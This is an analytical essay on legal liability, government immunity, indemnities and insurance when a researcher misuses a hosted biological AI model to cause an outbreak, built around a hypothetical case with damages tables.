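Google and OpenAI try to bind the institution. Anyone who accepts the AlphaGenome terms for an organisation confirms that they have explicit or implicit authority to do so, and OpenAI's biology form requires a declaration of authority. But an employee's claim to have authority isn't usually enough to bind a university. The university must have given the employee the power to sign, or have behaved in a way that made the operator reasonably believe it had.

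Many universities allow only certain officials to sign contracts. A postdoctoral researcher who clicks "I agree" may therefore bind only themselves, while a signature from the research contracts office binds the university. An operator that wants a dependable indemnity should get that office's signature. This would also help the operator assess the applicant, since the office would probably ask the researcher's department what the model was for.

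### Public universities and federal laboratories

Some public bodies can't lawfully give an open-ended indemnity. The Texas constitution, for example, forbids the state to create debts except in listed circumstances. A promise to pay an unknown sum at an unknown date looks like a debt, so Texas public universities commonly strike out indemnities or limit them to what state law allows. The courts have applied a similar rule to counties. In *Texas & New Orleans Railroad v. Galveston County* (1943), a county's promise to indemnify a railway company was void because the county had made no provision to pay for it.

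In a state with a strict rule, the phrase "to the extent permitted by law" can therefore reduce the indemnity to nothing. Some states are less strict. The University of California, for instance, commonly agrees to cover claims in proportion to its own negligence. But that would not help an operator much, because the operator wants protection from its own share of the damages.

The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials, including those at federal laboratories, to commit the government to payments before Congress has provided the money. An unlimited indemnity breaks this rule because nobody knows how much it will cost. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, wanted the government to repay what they had spent on veterans' claims. They argued that the government had implicitly promised to indemnify them when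 it ordered the chemical. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because the Act made it unlikely that any official would have made such a promise.

Congress has created exceptions to the Anti-Deficiency Act, including one for unusually hazardous defence contracts, but a scientist at a federal laboratory can't create one by accepting a website's terms. Under standard federal contract language, an indemnity in a supplier's click-through terms is unenforceable against the government if it would violate the Act.

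Operators plainly know about these limits. OpenAI excuses government customers that can't lawfully agree, and puts nothing in the indemnity's place. ATCC does put something in its place. A federal or state institution assumes liability to the extent provided by the Federal Tort Claims Act or the equivalent state law, which may be much less than a private buyer would owe. (A university that can't give an indemnity may still be open to a direct suit by the victims. Whether it is immune is a separate question.)

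British universities are mostly independent charities and can normally give indemnities. Their trustees would still have to justify promising more than the university owns.

### Claims caused by the operator's own carelessness

Even if a private university's contracts office signed a valid indemnity, the university could argue that it agreed to cover its researcher's misconduct, not the operator's. This would be the central dispute in the hypothetical case, because the operator's $500 million share is entirely damages for its own negligence.

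In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that an indemnity covers a party's own negligence only if the contract says so in specific terms. A general promise to cover "any loss" isn't enough. OpenAI's addendum and the indemnities in the Biohub and Benchling.ai terms don't mention the indemnified party's own negligence, so under Texas law those clauses would probably not cover an operator's negligence.

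California law is less predictable, and Google, Biohub and Benchling all choose it in the terms above. If an indemnity doesn't mention the protected party's negligence, California courts have traditionally applied it to passive negligence, such as failing to notice a danger, but not to active negligence. In *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975), which followed a fatal trench collapse, the state's supreme court held that this distinction doesn't always decide the case, because the contract's wording and the circumstances also matter. The court enforced the contractor's promise to indemnify the property owner.

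But the court also described active negligence broadly enough to include knowing about a careless act or omission and going along with it. An operator that overlooked a subtle pattern in the logs might count as passive. If its staff had read an alert about the researcher and left the account open for a month, a court could easily call that active. So the indemnity may fail in the cases that victims are most likely to win. A clause that expressly covered the operator's own negligence would avoid this problem, but a university would be less likely to sign it.

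Gross negligence makes an indemnity harder still to enforce, but American courts disagree about how much. Many will not enforce a contract that releases a company from liability to its own customer for gross negligence. The California Supreme Court took this position in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after a disabled girl drowned at a city camp for which her mother had signed a release. Some courts apply the same policy to indemnities, because a company that can always pass the cost to someone else has little reason to be careful.

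New York treats the two differently. In *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk* (1985), its highest court limited the public-policy bar on indemnities to injuries that the protected party caused intentionally. The court reasoned, as in *Thompson*, that an indemnity doesn't leave the victim without compensation. ATCC's agreement chooses New York law but makes an exception for gross negligence, so ATCC would not benefit from this rule.

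The New York approach is better for victims when the operator is insolvent, because it preserves another source of compensation. The stricter approach probably does more to prevent an attack. But the threat of an unenforceable indemnity may add little deterrence for a non-profit that would close after losing the lawsuit anyway.

### What has happened to researchers who broke data agreements

People have already broken the agreements for sensitive research data, so there is some evidence about how providers respond. They usually remove access.

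In 2022, Cleveland State University dismissed a tenured professor, a vetted user of NIH's controlled genetic data, after NIH found that he had used the data for unapproved research on race and intelligence. NIH also cut off his access, but neither penalty could undo the papers he had already published.

UK Biobank has had trouble with both carelessness and apparent dishonesty. Some researchers have accidentally posted participants' data online with their code, and the charity has sent legal notices to the code-sharing website GitHub to have the data removed. In April 2026, the British government told Parliament that sellers had advertised UK Biobank data on Chinese shopping websites owned by Alibaba. The charity suspended the research institutions the data appeared to have come from, and Alibaba removed the listings.

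Since April 2025, NIH has also tried to prevent breaches by barring institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from its controlled-access data. The ban is easy to enforce when applicants are honest, but it wouldn't have stopped the professor in Ohio.

No data provider appears to have recovered a large sum under an indemnity after any of these breaches. This is unsurprising, because a leak of data without names often causes harm that is difficult to price, and an indemnity pays only if a third party brings a claim. An outbreak would produce thousands of claims backed by hospital bills. The contracts might then matter much more, but nobody has tested them near that scale.

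Suspension would also come too late after a biological attack. A model operator can prevent harm if it acts on a broken rule while the researcher is still querying the model. A data provider often lacks that chance because it may discover the breach only when the data turns up somewhere else.

### The invented case with a private and a state university

Suppose the university in the invented case is private and has $1 billion available to pay damages. Its contracts office signed an agreement to indemnify the non-profit that expressly covers the non-profit's own negligence. The court applies several-only liability.

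The operator owes the victims $500 million, and the indemnity requires the university to cover all of it. The university also owes $200 million for its own carelessness, so it owes $700 million in total. With the developer's $100 million, the victims receive $800 million. The indemnity, which the operator wanted for its own protection, more than doubles the victims' compensation. Without it, the operator could pay only $70 million, and the victims would receive $370 million in total.

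California law distinguishes indemnities that take effect as soon as the protected party becomes liable from those that only repay money it has already paid. Under the first kind, the bankrupt operator has a $500 million claim against the university, and the money can go to its creditors, mostly the victims. Under the second, the operator may struggle to recover more than the $70 million it paid.

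Now suppose the university belongs to a state that bars it from giving indemnities, but that victims can still sue it for its own negligence. The $500 million stays with the operator, which pays $70 million and closes. A private university that had insisted on Google's exception for the provider's negligence would leave the operator in the same position:

| University and clause | University pays for the operator | Operator pays from its own funds | Victims receive from all three organisations |
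|---|---|---|---|
| Private; clause covers the operator's negligence | $500 million | $0 | $800 million |
| Private; clause excludes the operator's negligence | $0 | $70 million | $370 million |
| State; no valid indemnity | $0 | $70 million | $370 million |

An exception for negligence does less damage to the operator where the law also makes it pay for the researcher's fault. Under section 14 of the *Restatement*, the operator would owe $1.7 billion, of which $1.2 billion is the researcher's share. Even with Google's exception, the operator could try to pass on that $1.2 billion and pay only its own $500 million. The university would reply that the exception should apply to the whole loss because the operator's carelessness helped to cause all of it. In any case, the university wouldn't have enough money to pay $1.2 billion.

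These results give an operator a reason to prefer private universities, even though a state university's researchers are no more likely to misuse the model. The operator could instead ask state universities to buy insurance, or charge them more. It could also use the NIH data approach for every university and accept that it will pay for its own mistakes. That would at least give it the same reason to vet every applicant carefully.

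A private university with good lawyers would probably ask to cap its indemnity. If the cap were $50 million, the operator could pay the victims $120 million instead of $70 million, and they would receive $420 million in total. The operator would still owe $380 million that it couldn't pay.

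## Operators and institutions with legal immunity

The non-profit in the hypothetical case can't afford its $500 million share. A government operator could have enough money and still pay nothing, because governments and some international bodies are immune from many lawsuits.

### Suing a federal operator

Under *sovereign immunity*, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for injuries that federal employees negligently cause in the course of their work, if a private person would be liable in the same circumstances. A judge decides the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages. But the Act sets no cap on ordinary damages, and a standing fund at the Treasury pays most awards. Victims who won against a federal enclave could collect the whole $500 million.

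Some exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act exclude whole groups of outbreak victims. The Act doesn't cover injuries suffered in a foreign country or losses caused by a federal quarantine. It doesn't allow strict liability either. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a suit over damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom, the US Supreme Court held that the government must have done something negligent or wrongful, however dangerous the activity. Arguing that a high-risk model is abnormally dangerous therefore won't make a federal agency liable.

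### The discretionary-function exception

The Act also bars claims based on an official's use of discretion. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that Congress wanted to stop judges from second-guessing decisions based on social, economic and political policy. Courts ask two questions:

1. Did the employee have a choice, or did a statute, regulation or agency policy say what to do?
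2. If there was a choice, was it the kind that policy considerations could guide?

Under the discretionary function exception, the government is immune only if its conduct involved a choice and the choice was of a kind that could be based on policy considerations. This is still a strong defence. After the Supreme Court last adjusted the test in 1991, the government won roughly three-quarters of the reported disputes over it.

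Victims can sue the federal government despite its immunity when officials break a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving the test data that regulations required. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore such a rule.

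The closest parallel to a badly vetted outside user is the FBI's background check on Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. When Roof tried to buy a pistol that April, the check turned up a drug arrest that might have disqualified him. An FBI examiner asked the county sheriff's office for the report, and the office replied that the Columbia police had it. She contacted the West Columbia police instead, and did nothing more when they said the arrest wasn't theirs. Federal law allowed the dealer to complete the sale after three business days without an answer.

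The FBI's written procedures required examiners to contact the arresting agency. In *Sanders v. United States* (2019), the Fourth Circuit held that neither the discretionary-function exception nor a separate immunity in the gun law protected the government. According to the South Carolina Law Review (2019), an agency's internal procedures can remove its immunity if they are mandatory rather than guidance. The government later settled with survivors and victims' families for $88 million, according to Michigan Public's *Families in Charleston church massacre reach $88M settlement with DOJ* (2021).

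By the same reasoning, a federal enclave would probably lose this defence if its staff skipped a telephone call that its manual required. The defence would be much stronger if the manual told staff to make whatever enquiries seemed appropriate. Broader decisions look safer still. The FBI's decision not to give its examiners access to another police database, partly because searches of it returned little, seems much closer to policy than a misdirected fax does. So does a decision to host a model without real-time blocking of its answers.

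The law is less clear when an employee has a choice but makes a mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) describes a suit by a family near Atlanta whose house FBI agents raided by mistake. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the exception covers such an error. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, doubted that it does, because the choice has to involve a policy judgement. If she is right, the government would struggle to defend a reviewer who overlooked an alert.

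### When the attacker works for the government

The Act also excludes any claim "arising out of" assault or battery. In July 2011, the U.S. government used this exception to ask Judge Hurley to dismiss the anthrax suit by Robert Stevens's widow. Its argument had four steps:

1. Deliberately infecting someone through the post is a battery.
2. A claim that managers carelessly hired or supervised the attacker still arises out of that battery, even if the victim calls it negligence.
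3. Victims can avoid the exception only if the government broke a duty that had nothing to do with employing the attacker.
4. Only personnel measures could have stopped Bruce Ivins. Locks keep strangers out, but Ivins was allowed in, and even a strip search won't find a spore under a fingernail. That leaves background checks, psychological evaluation and supervision, which are all part of employing someone.

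The government cited *Acosta v. United States* (2001), in which a postal worker shot two people in a post office lobby. He had shown 15 of the 16 warning signs in the Postal Service's plan for dealing with threats, but the court dismissed the suit.

The third step comes from the Supreme Court's *Sheridan v. United States* (1988). Three naval medical staff found an off-duty colleague, Carr, lying drunk in a hospital building. They tried to take him to the emergency room, but fled when they saw his rifle, and told nobody. That evening Carr fired at a passing car and injured someone in it. The Court held that the exception did not bar the claim. The hospital had taken on a duty to deal with a drunk, armed man, and would have had the same duty if Carr had been a patient or visitor.

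The majority left open whether victims can ever sue over negligent hiring or supervision. Justice Kennedy and the three dissenters would have barred such claims, and most federal appeals courts that have considered the question now bar them. The Sheridans eventually lost because the lower court decided that their claim was really about supervision.

A claim against the government can still go ahead when the attacker is a federal employee. In an Eighth Circuit case, a trainee in the Job Corps, a federal training programme, hit a man over the head with a glass bottle. The law counts such trainees as federal employees, but the court relied on *Sheridan* and allowed the claim.

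The government's fourth step is persuasive for a laboratory but much weaker for an enclave. Nobody can search a scientist for a single bacterium, but every answer from a hosted model passes through the operator's machines, so the operator can screen and log a staff scientist's queries with the software it uses for everyone else. If it ignored an alert about a staff scientist that it would have had to act on for an outside user, victims could argue that its duty, like the hospital's in *Sheridan*, did not depend on employment. The government would reply, as it did about Ivins, that the scientist had access only because of the job.

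No court has chosen between these arguments. Hurley said in 2005 that it was too early to consider the exception, and the government settled before he ruled on the 2011 motion. The family accepted a twentieth of what it had sought, which suggests that the government's defences greatly reduced the settlement, although the difficulty of proving causation would also have reduced it.

For a federal enclave, the likely results are as follows:

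| What the victims complain about | Attacker is a staff scientist | Attacker is an outside user |
|---|---|---|
| Careless hiring or vetting | Probably barred as arising out of a battery | Allowed if the agency broke a mandatory rule, otherwise probably barred |
| An ignored alert | Arguable under *Sheridan*, but only if the discretionary-function exception doesn't apply either | Allowed if a rule required action, arguable if staff simply missed it |
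| The decision to leave out a safeguard | Probably barred as policy | Probably barred as policy |

A former employee counts as an outsider. Devin Kelley had left the US Air Force by the time he killed 26 people at a Texas church in 2017, and the Air Force had failed to report his record to the gun background-check system. A federal court held the government liable, and the Justice Department agreed to settle for $144.5 million. So if a federal enclave dismissed a scientist but forgot to close the account, and the scientist used it to carry out an attack a month later, the victims would have a stronger claim than if the scientist still worked there.

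### Contractors that run government laboratories

Private companies, non-profits and universities run most of the US national laboratories under contract. The Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't cover contractors, so victims would sue them under state law. The contractor might argue that it was only following the government's instructions.

The *government-contractor defence* comes mainly from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father blamed the manufacturer for an escape hatch that opened outwards, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers the supplier knew about. *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940) similarly protects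 a contractor that carries out work the government validly authorised.

The Supreme Court limited the defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a case about an insider. Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked for a subcontractor of Fluor at an American air base in Afghanistan. The US military had vetted him, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban and approved him anyway. Fluor was supposed to escort him whenever he was outside his workplace. In 2016 he blew himself up on the base, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army found that Fluor had let him walk around alone for nearly an hour and borrow tools he used to make the bomb.

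Lower courts dismissed a wounded soldier's suit against Fluor, a military contractor, because it arose from combat operations. The Supreme Court revived the suit by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about. No court has yet decided whether Fluor was negligent.

A national laboratory's enclave could easily divide the work in the same way, with a government department approving users and a contractor monitoring them. If the contractor followed the department's vetting instructions exactly, it would have a good defence to a complaint about those instructions. It would have no good defence if the contract required a daily review of alerts and the contractor checked them only monthly. If the contract didn't mention alerts, ordinary state law would probably apply, because the contractor could have been more careful without breaking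 its contract.

The contractor would no doubt blame the department for approving the researcher, as Justice Alito, dissenting, expected Fluor to blame the military. In a state with several-only liability, a jury might then assign part of the fault to the department, which the victims can't sue, and they would lose that share of their damages.

A contractor can't use *Yearsley* to avoid a trial altogether. SCOTUSblog reports that in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court called *Yearsley* a defence on the merits, not an immunity. A contractor that fails to get a case dismissed on this ground must therefore normally wait until after the trial to appeal.

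Some contractors have a federal indemnity, which protects them better than a legal defence. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets certain federal agencies indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks if this would help national defence. The indemnity pays for losses that insurance doesn't cover. It can cover the contractor's own negligence, but not wilful misconduct or bad faith by its senior managers. In 1998, the Army gave one to the maker of the military's anthrax vaccine.

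If the operator in the hypothetical case had such an indemnity, its insurer would pay $20 million and the government $480 million, so the victims would receive the operator's full share. But an agency has to approve the indemnity and define the risk in the contract, and it might not accept that a model for academic biologists has much to do with national defence.

### State universities

American states have their own sovereign immunity. Victims generally can't sue a state university in federal court without the state's consent, and since *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019) they can't sue it in another state's courts either. If an outbreak began at a public university in Texas, a family in Ohio would have to bring its claim in Texas, on whatever terms the Texas legislature allows.

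Those terms limit how much victims can recover. The Texas Tort Claims Act caps the state's liability for injury and death at $250,000 per person and $500,000 per occurrence. In the invented case, the university's 10% share was $200 million. If an attack on 5,000 people counts as one occurrence, a Texas public university would owe them $500,000 in total, or $100 each.

Victims might recover nothing from a public university in Texas. Apart from accidents involving vehicles and machinery, the Texas Tort Claims Act mostly covers injuries from the condition or use of tangible property. In *University of Texas Medical Branch v. York* (1994), the state's supreme court held that information in medical records is not tangible property. A university could argue that a model's answers aren't either. If the researcher used the university's laboratory equipment or materials, victims would do better to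 base their claim on those.

Texas also excludes claims arising out of intentional wrongs, but it distinguishes between employees and outsiders much as *Sheridan* does. In *Delaney v. University of Houston* (1992), an intruder raped a student in her dormitory after the university failed to repair a broken lock. The court let her sue because the attacker didn't work for the university. That reasoning wouldn't help a plaintiff whose attacker was a university researcher, as in the invented case.

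### International organisations

An international body might be a natural host for a model that scientists in many countries want to use. In the United States, a 1945 law gives such bodies the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. For decades, many courts treated that immunity as almost complete.

In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian farmers and fishermen sued a member of the World Bank Group that had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant. They said the plant had polluted their land and water, and that the lender had failed to enforce its own environmental conditions. The Supreme Court held that international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments do today, which doesn't cover commercial activity in the United States.

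An enclave that sold subscriptions to drug companies would probably be engaged in commercial activity, but one that gave academics free access might not be. It also matters where the carelessness occurred. The Indian plaintiffs eventually lost because the lower courts decided that their suit was mainly about conduct in India. If an organisation vetted its users in Geneva, American victims could lose for the same reason.

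Some organisations also have complete immunity under their own treaties. United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed nearly 10,000 people. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the UN was immune from the victims' suit, even though the UN had not given them the other means of settling claims that its treaty calls for.

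### Public authorities in England

English law gives public bodies much less protection. Since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people have been able to sue central government for most torts as if it were a private person, and there is no general cap on damages. *Dorset Yacht* and *Hartwell*, which victims of a misused model would cite, were both claims against governments.

Whether the public body owed the victims a duty at all is a harder question. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the police had owed no duty of care in negligence to a woman whose former partner killed her after they responded too slowly to her emergency call. A private operator could also argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from crime, so whether the enclave is public or private matters less to a victim in England.

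### Whether public operators should be immune

The table shows what different operators would pay towards the $500 million share in the invented case. It assumes that the victims have proved negligence and that each party owes only its own share:

| Operator | Victims receive from or on behalf of the operator |
|---|---|
| Private non-profit | $70 million |
| Federal agency that broke a mandatory vetting rule for an outside user | $500 million |
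| Federal agency whose own scientist attacked, if the 2011 argument succeeds | $0 |
| Federal contractor with a Public Law 85-804 indemnity | $500 million |
| Texas public university | $500,000 at most |
| International body with complete immunity | $0 |

The usual argument for immunity is that public bodies would otherwise refuse to take on dangerous but useful work. This is plausible for a state university, because its governors might never approve an enclave that could cost the university $500 million, and academics who can't afford a commercial service would then have no enclave to use. The argument is less convincing for the federal government, which could pay $500 million for about $1.50 per American.

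Removing immunity could also make contracts more expensive. A commentator quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* expects contractors without immunity, insurance or an indemnity to charge the government more. Taxpayers would then pay for the risk in advance, but that seems fairer than leaving the people who fall ill to bear it.

The obvious objection to immunity is that it leaves victims uncompensated. Victims face the same medical bills whether the attacker was a federal scientist or a visiting researcher, and they had no say in who ran the enclave.

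It is harder to say how much less careful immunity makes an operator. The Treasury, not the agency, usually pays awards under the Federal Tort Claims Act, so even a lawsuit that immunity does not block may not worry an agency's managers much, and they may be more afraid of a congressional hearing. A state university that pays claims from its own budget has more reason to be careful, but a $500,000 cap on its liability removes most of that reason.

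The discretionary-function exception may also lead agencies to write worse rules. After *Sanders*, a cautious government lawyer might tell an enclave to replace "staff must telephone the institution" with "staff should consider telephoning the institution". The change would help the government in court, but staff would probably telephone institutions less often.

A narrower immunity would keep much of the benefit. It could protect an agency's decision to host a model, or to admit academics as well as companies, without protecting staff who ignored an alert or skipped a check. Sotomayor's reading of the exception is close to this. The indemnity under Public Law 85-804 goes further because it both protects the operator and pays the victims. However, a contractor that knows the government will pay has less financial reason to be careful.

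A developer should also consider the financial risk before choosing an immune host. Under joint and several liability, the developer might have to pay the host's share of the damages, with little chance of recovering the money from a host it cannot sue.

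## Why assets and insurance would not cover a large outbreak

Even without legal immunity, an operator can pay only from its own assets and insurance. In the hypothetical case, these would cover $70 million of its $500 million share, assuming the insurer accepts the claim. The shortfall leaves victims without full compensation and weakens the operator's incentive to prevent the attack.

### The judgment-proof problem

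The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied parties that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a debt of $100,000 like a debt of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose a party spends *x* a year on care, the yearly chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), and an accident would cause harm *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. Suppose also that the party must pay for any accident it causes, whether or not it was careless, but its assets *y* are less than *L*. If it weighs only its average costs, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, and so spends too little on care.

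Suppose the non-profit in the invented case could buy a precaution for $1 million a year that cuts the yearly chance of the $2 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.04%. That drop of 0.06 percentage points saves $1.2 million a year in expected harm, so the precaution is worth buying. But an operator that can lose only $70 million saves $42,000 and will not buy it. (If its insurer would pay $20 million of the loss, and charges the same premium either way, the non-profit itself saves only $30,000.)

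Shavell found that negligence law reduces the problem, because a party that takes proper care owes nothing even if the accident happens. Under Learned Hand's approach, leaving out this precaution would be careless. Buying it would therefore remove the whole 0.1% chance of having to pay:

| Most the operator can lose | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does it buy the $1 million precaution? |
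|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | $42,000 | $70,000 | No |
| $500 million | $300,000 | $500,000 | No |
| $1.2 billion | $720,000 | $1.2 million | Only under negligence |
| $2 billion | $1.2 million | $2 million | Yes |

The $500 million row also applies to a rich operator in a state where each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, so an operator that is able to pay may still take too little care.

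Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence does. That could matter for a monitoring system, which is expensive, but the non-profit would save far less than $1 million under either rule.

Limited assets can also lead a party to take on an activity it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A small non-profit might similarly agree to host a model that a richer organisation had turned down.

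Such a party also has little reason to buy enough insurance. At a 0.1% yearly chance of a claim, a fair premium for $500 million of cover would be $500,000. The non-profit has only $50 million of its own to protect, so $450,000 of that premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

The model leaves out motives other than money. The people who run a non-profit enclave presumably don't want to help cause an epidemic, and they might buy the precaution for that reason alone. But safety competes with other good uses of their limited budget, and the threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker reason to spend on it than the size of the harm would suggest.

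### The researcher's intent and the operator's negligence

*General liability insurance* is the policy most likely to pay people who fall ill. It covers an organisation's liability for accidental injury to outsiders and damage to their property. The standard American form excludes injury that the insured party expected or intended.

An operator accused of careless vetting would argue that its negligence counts as an accident under its insurance policy, even if the researcher intended the harm. The operator did not intend the harm, and its policy does not normally insure outside researchers. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a construction company's employee had sexually abused a student at a school where the company was working. The California Supreme Court held that the company's alleged negligence in hiring and supervising him could count as an accident under its policy, even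 though he acted deliberately.

Claiming on insurance is harder for a university, because its policy often insures its employees too. If the policy excludes injury intended by "the insured", courts usually consider each insured party's intent separately. If it excludes injury intended by "any insured", one researcher's intent may also remove the university's cover for that injury.

Some policies expressly exclude liability for employees' deliberate acts. In *Burnett v International Insurance Company of Hanover* (2021), a doorman in Aberdeen had killed a customer with a neck hold, and his employer had such a policy. The UK Supreme Court made the insurer pay because the doorman had not meant to cause serious injury. That reasoning would not help a university whose researcher set out to infect strangers.

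Insurers can also exclude a type of crime regardless of who commits it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, proposed a new assault-or-battery exclusion for use from January 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Deliberately infecting someone is a battery. In *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing* (1996), New York's highest court applied an assault exclusion to a tenant's negligence claim against her landlord, because she would have had no claim without the assault. By that reasoning, an operator whose policy had such an exclusion would not be covered for claims over a deliberate infection, even if the operator itself was only negligent.

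### Disease exclusions and other policies

Since 2009, ISO has also offered insurers a communicable-disease exclusion for general liability policies. It applies even if the victim accuses the policyholder of negligent supervision or of failing to prevent the disease from spreading. A policy with this exclusion would probably pay nothing after an epidemic. Unless it also excluded biological agents or terrorism, it might still pay after an anthrax attack, because anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person. Insurers sometimes also argue that a germ is a "contaminant" under a pollution exclusion, and courts have disagreed about this.

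The other policies that an operator or university might hold are mostly for different kinds of loss:

| Policy | What it mainly covers | Likely problem after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Accidental injury and property damage | Exclusions for disease, battery, terrorism or AI |
| Professional liability | Clients' losses from poor professional work | Often excludes bodily injury |
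| Cyber | Data breaches, hacking and interrupted computer services | Usually excludes bodily injury, and a vetted user with a valid login may not count as a hacker |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims that managers ran the organisation badly | Usually excludes bodily injury, though it may cover a related suit over mismanagement |

Life-sciences companies can buy specialist policies that cover injuries from their products or clinical trials. An operator would still have to check whether such a policy treats access to a model as a product or service, and whether it has its own exclusion for biological weapons.

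Legal fees can reduce the cover further. Under many professional, cyber and directors' policies, each dollar the insurer spends on lawyers comes out of the policy limit. If the insurer spent $5 million defending an operator with a $20 million policy of this kind, $15 million would be left for victims.

### The AI exclusions of 2026

*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO introduced in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, so it wouldn't affect a claim from someone who caught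 a disease.

Whether these exclusions apply to a biological model depends on how they define generative AI. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a page from an association of American insurance agents, the term covers any system that has learned from data and can produce content or answers of its own. Writing, pictures and computer code are among the examples in the definition, but it isn't limited to them. GPT-Rosalind clearly qualifies, and a model that designs new proteins probably does. A program that only scores whether two proteins will interact is a more doubtful case. Courts usually read an unclear exclusion in the policyholder's favour, but an operator shouldn't rely on winning that argument after an outbreak.

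The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary policies. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion applies to the use or development of AI and to the policyholder's own procedures for AI. It seems to rule out coverage for a complaint that an operator's board had set weak rules for reviewing alerts.

Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the ISO forms. He told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them, and argued that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly, although she thinks some will charge extra for AI risks instead.

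A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover losses it causes. The law firm Fenwick compares this to "silent cyber", the cover for computer attacks that older policies provided by accident until insurers excluded it or sold it separately. So an operator with an older policy may have better cover than one that has just renewed.

New AI insurance may not fill the gap. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A biological model that gave a malicious researcher accurate answers would have performed as expected, so such a policy might not cover the resulting losses.

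The largest developers would also struggle to cover the damages. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. If OpenAI bore both the operator's and the developer's shares of liability in the invented case, it would owe $600 million and have to pay at least half of that itself.

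### The US terrorism backstop

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance and commits the federal government to sharing their losses.

The US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (Federal Insurance Office, 2026) describes how insurers and the government share losses from terrorism. The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack and the industry's insured losses from certified attacks reach $200 million in a year. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that.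 Insurers and the government together pay no more than $100 billion a year.

Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in eligible premiums last year and now owes $300 million in claims. It bears the first $200 million and a fifth of the rest, and the Treasury pays the remaining $80 million. The Treasury's payment goes to the insurer and doesn't raise any policy's limit. If the invented non-profit's policy covered the attack, victims would still get at most $20 million from it.

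The programme would be a poor fit for an attack by a vetted researcher in several ways:

- **Motive.** The attacker must be trying to coerce the public or influence the government. A private grudge wouldn't count. (An insurer might then struggle to rely on a terrorism exclusion as well, depending on how the policy defines terrorism.)
- **Type of policy.** The programme doesn't apply to professional liability insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) adds that it doesn't cover losses in health or life insurance either.
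- **Biological exclusions.** An insurer that excludes biological harm in general doesn't have to cover it when a terrorist causes it. The Federal Insurance Office reports that many insurers exclude it to some extent.

Workers' compensation is the main exception to the last point. State law requires it to cover injuries at work from any cause, including a biological attack, and sets no overall limit. A technician infected in the university's laboratory could therefore be much better covered than a passenger infected on a train.

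The market for biological cover may be growing. The broker Marsh told the Treasury that several insurers now sell separate policies for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological terrorism, and that it expected more to follow. But Lloyd's told the Treasury that the private market could not solve the problem. Both could be right, because a company may be able to buy some biological cover but not enough.

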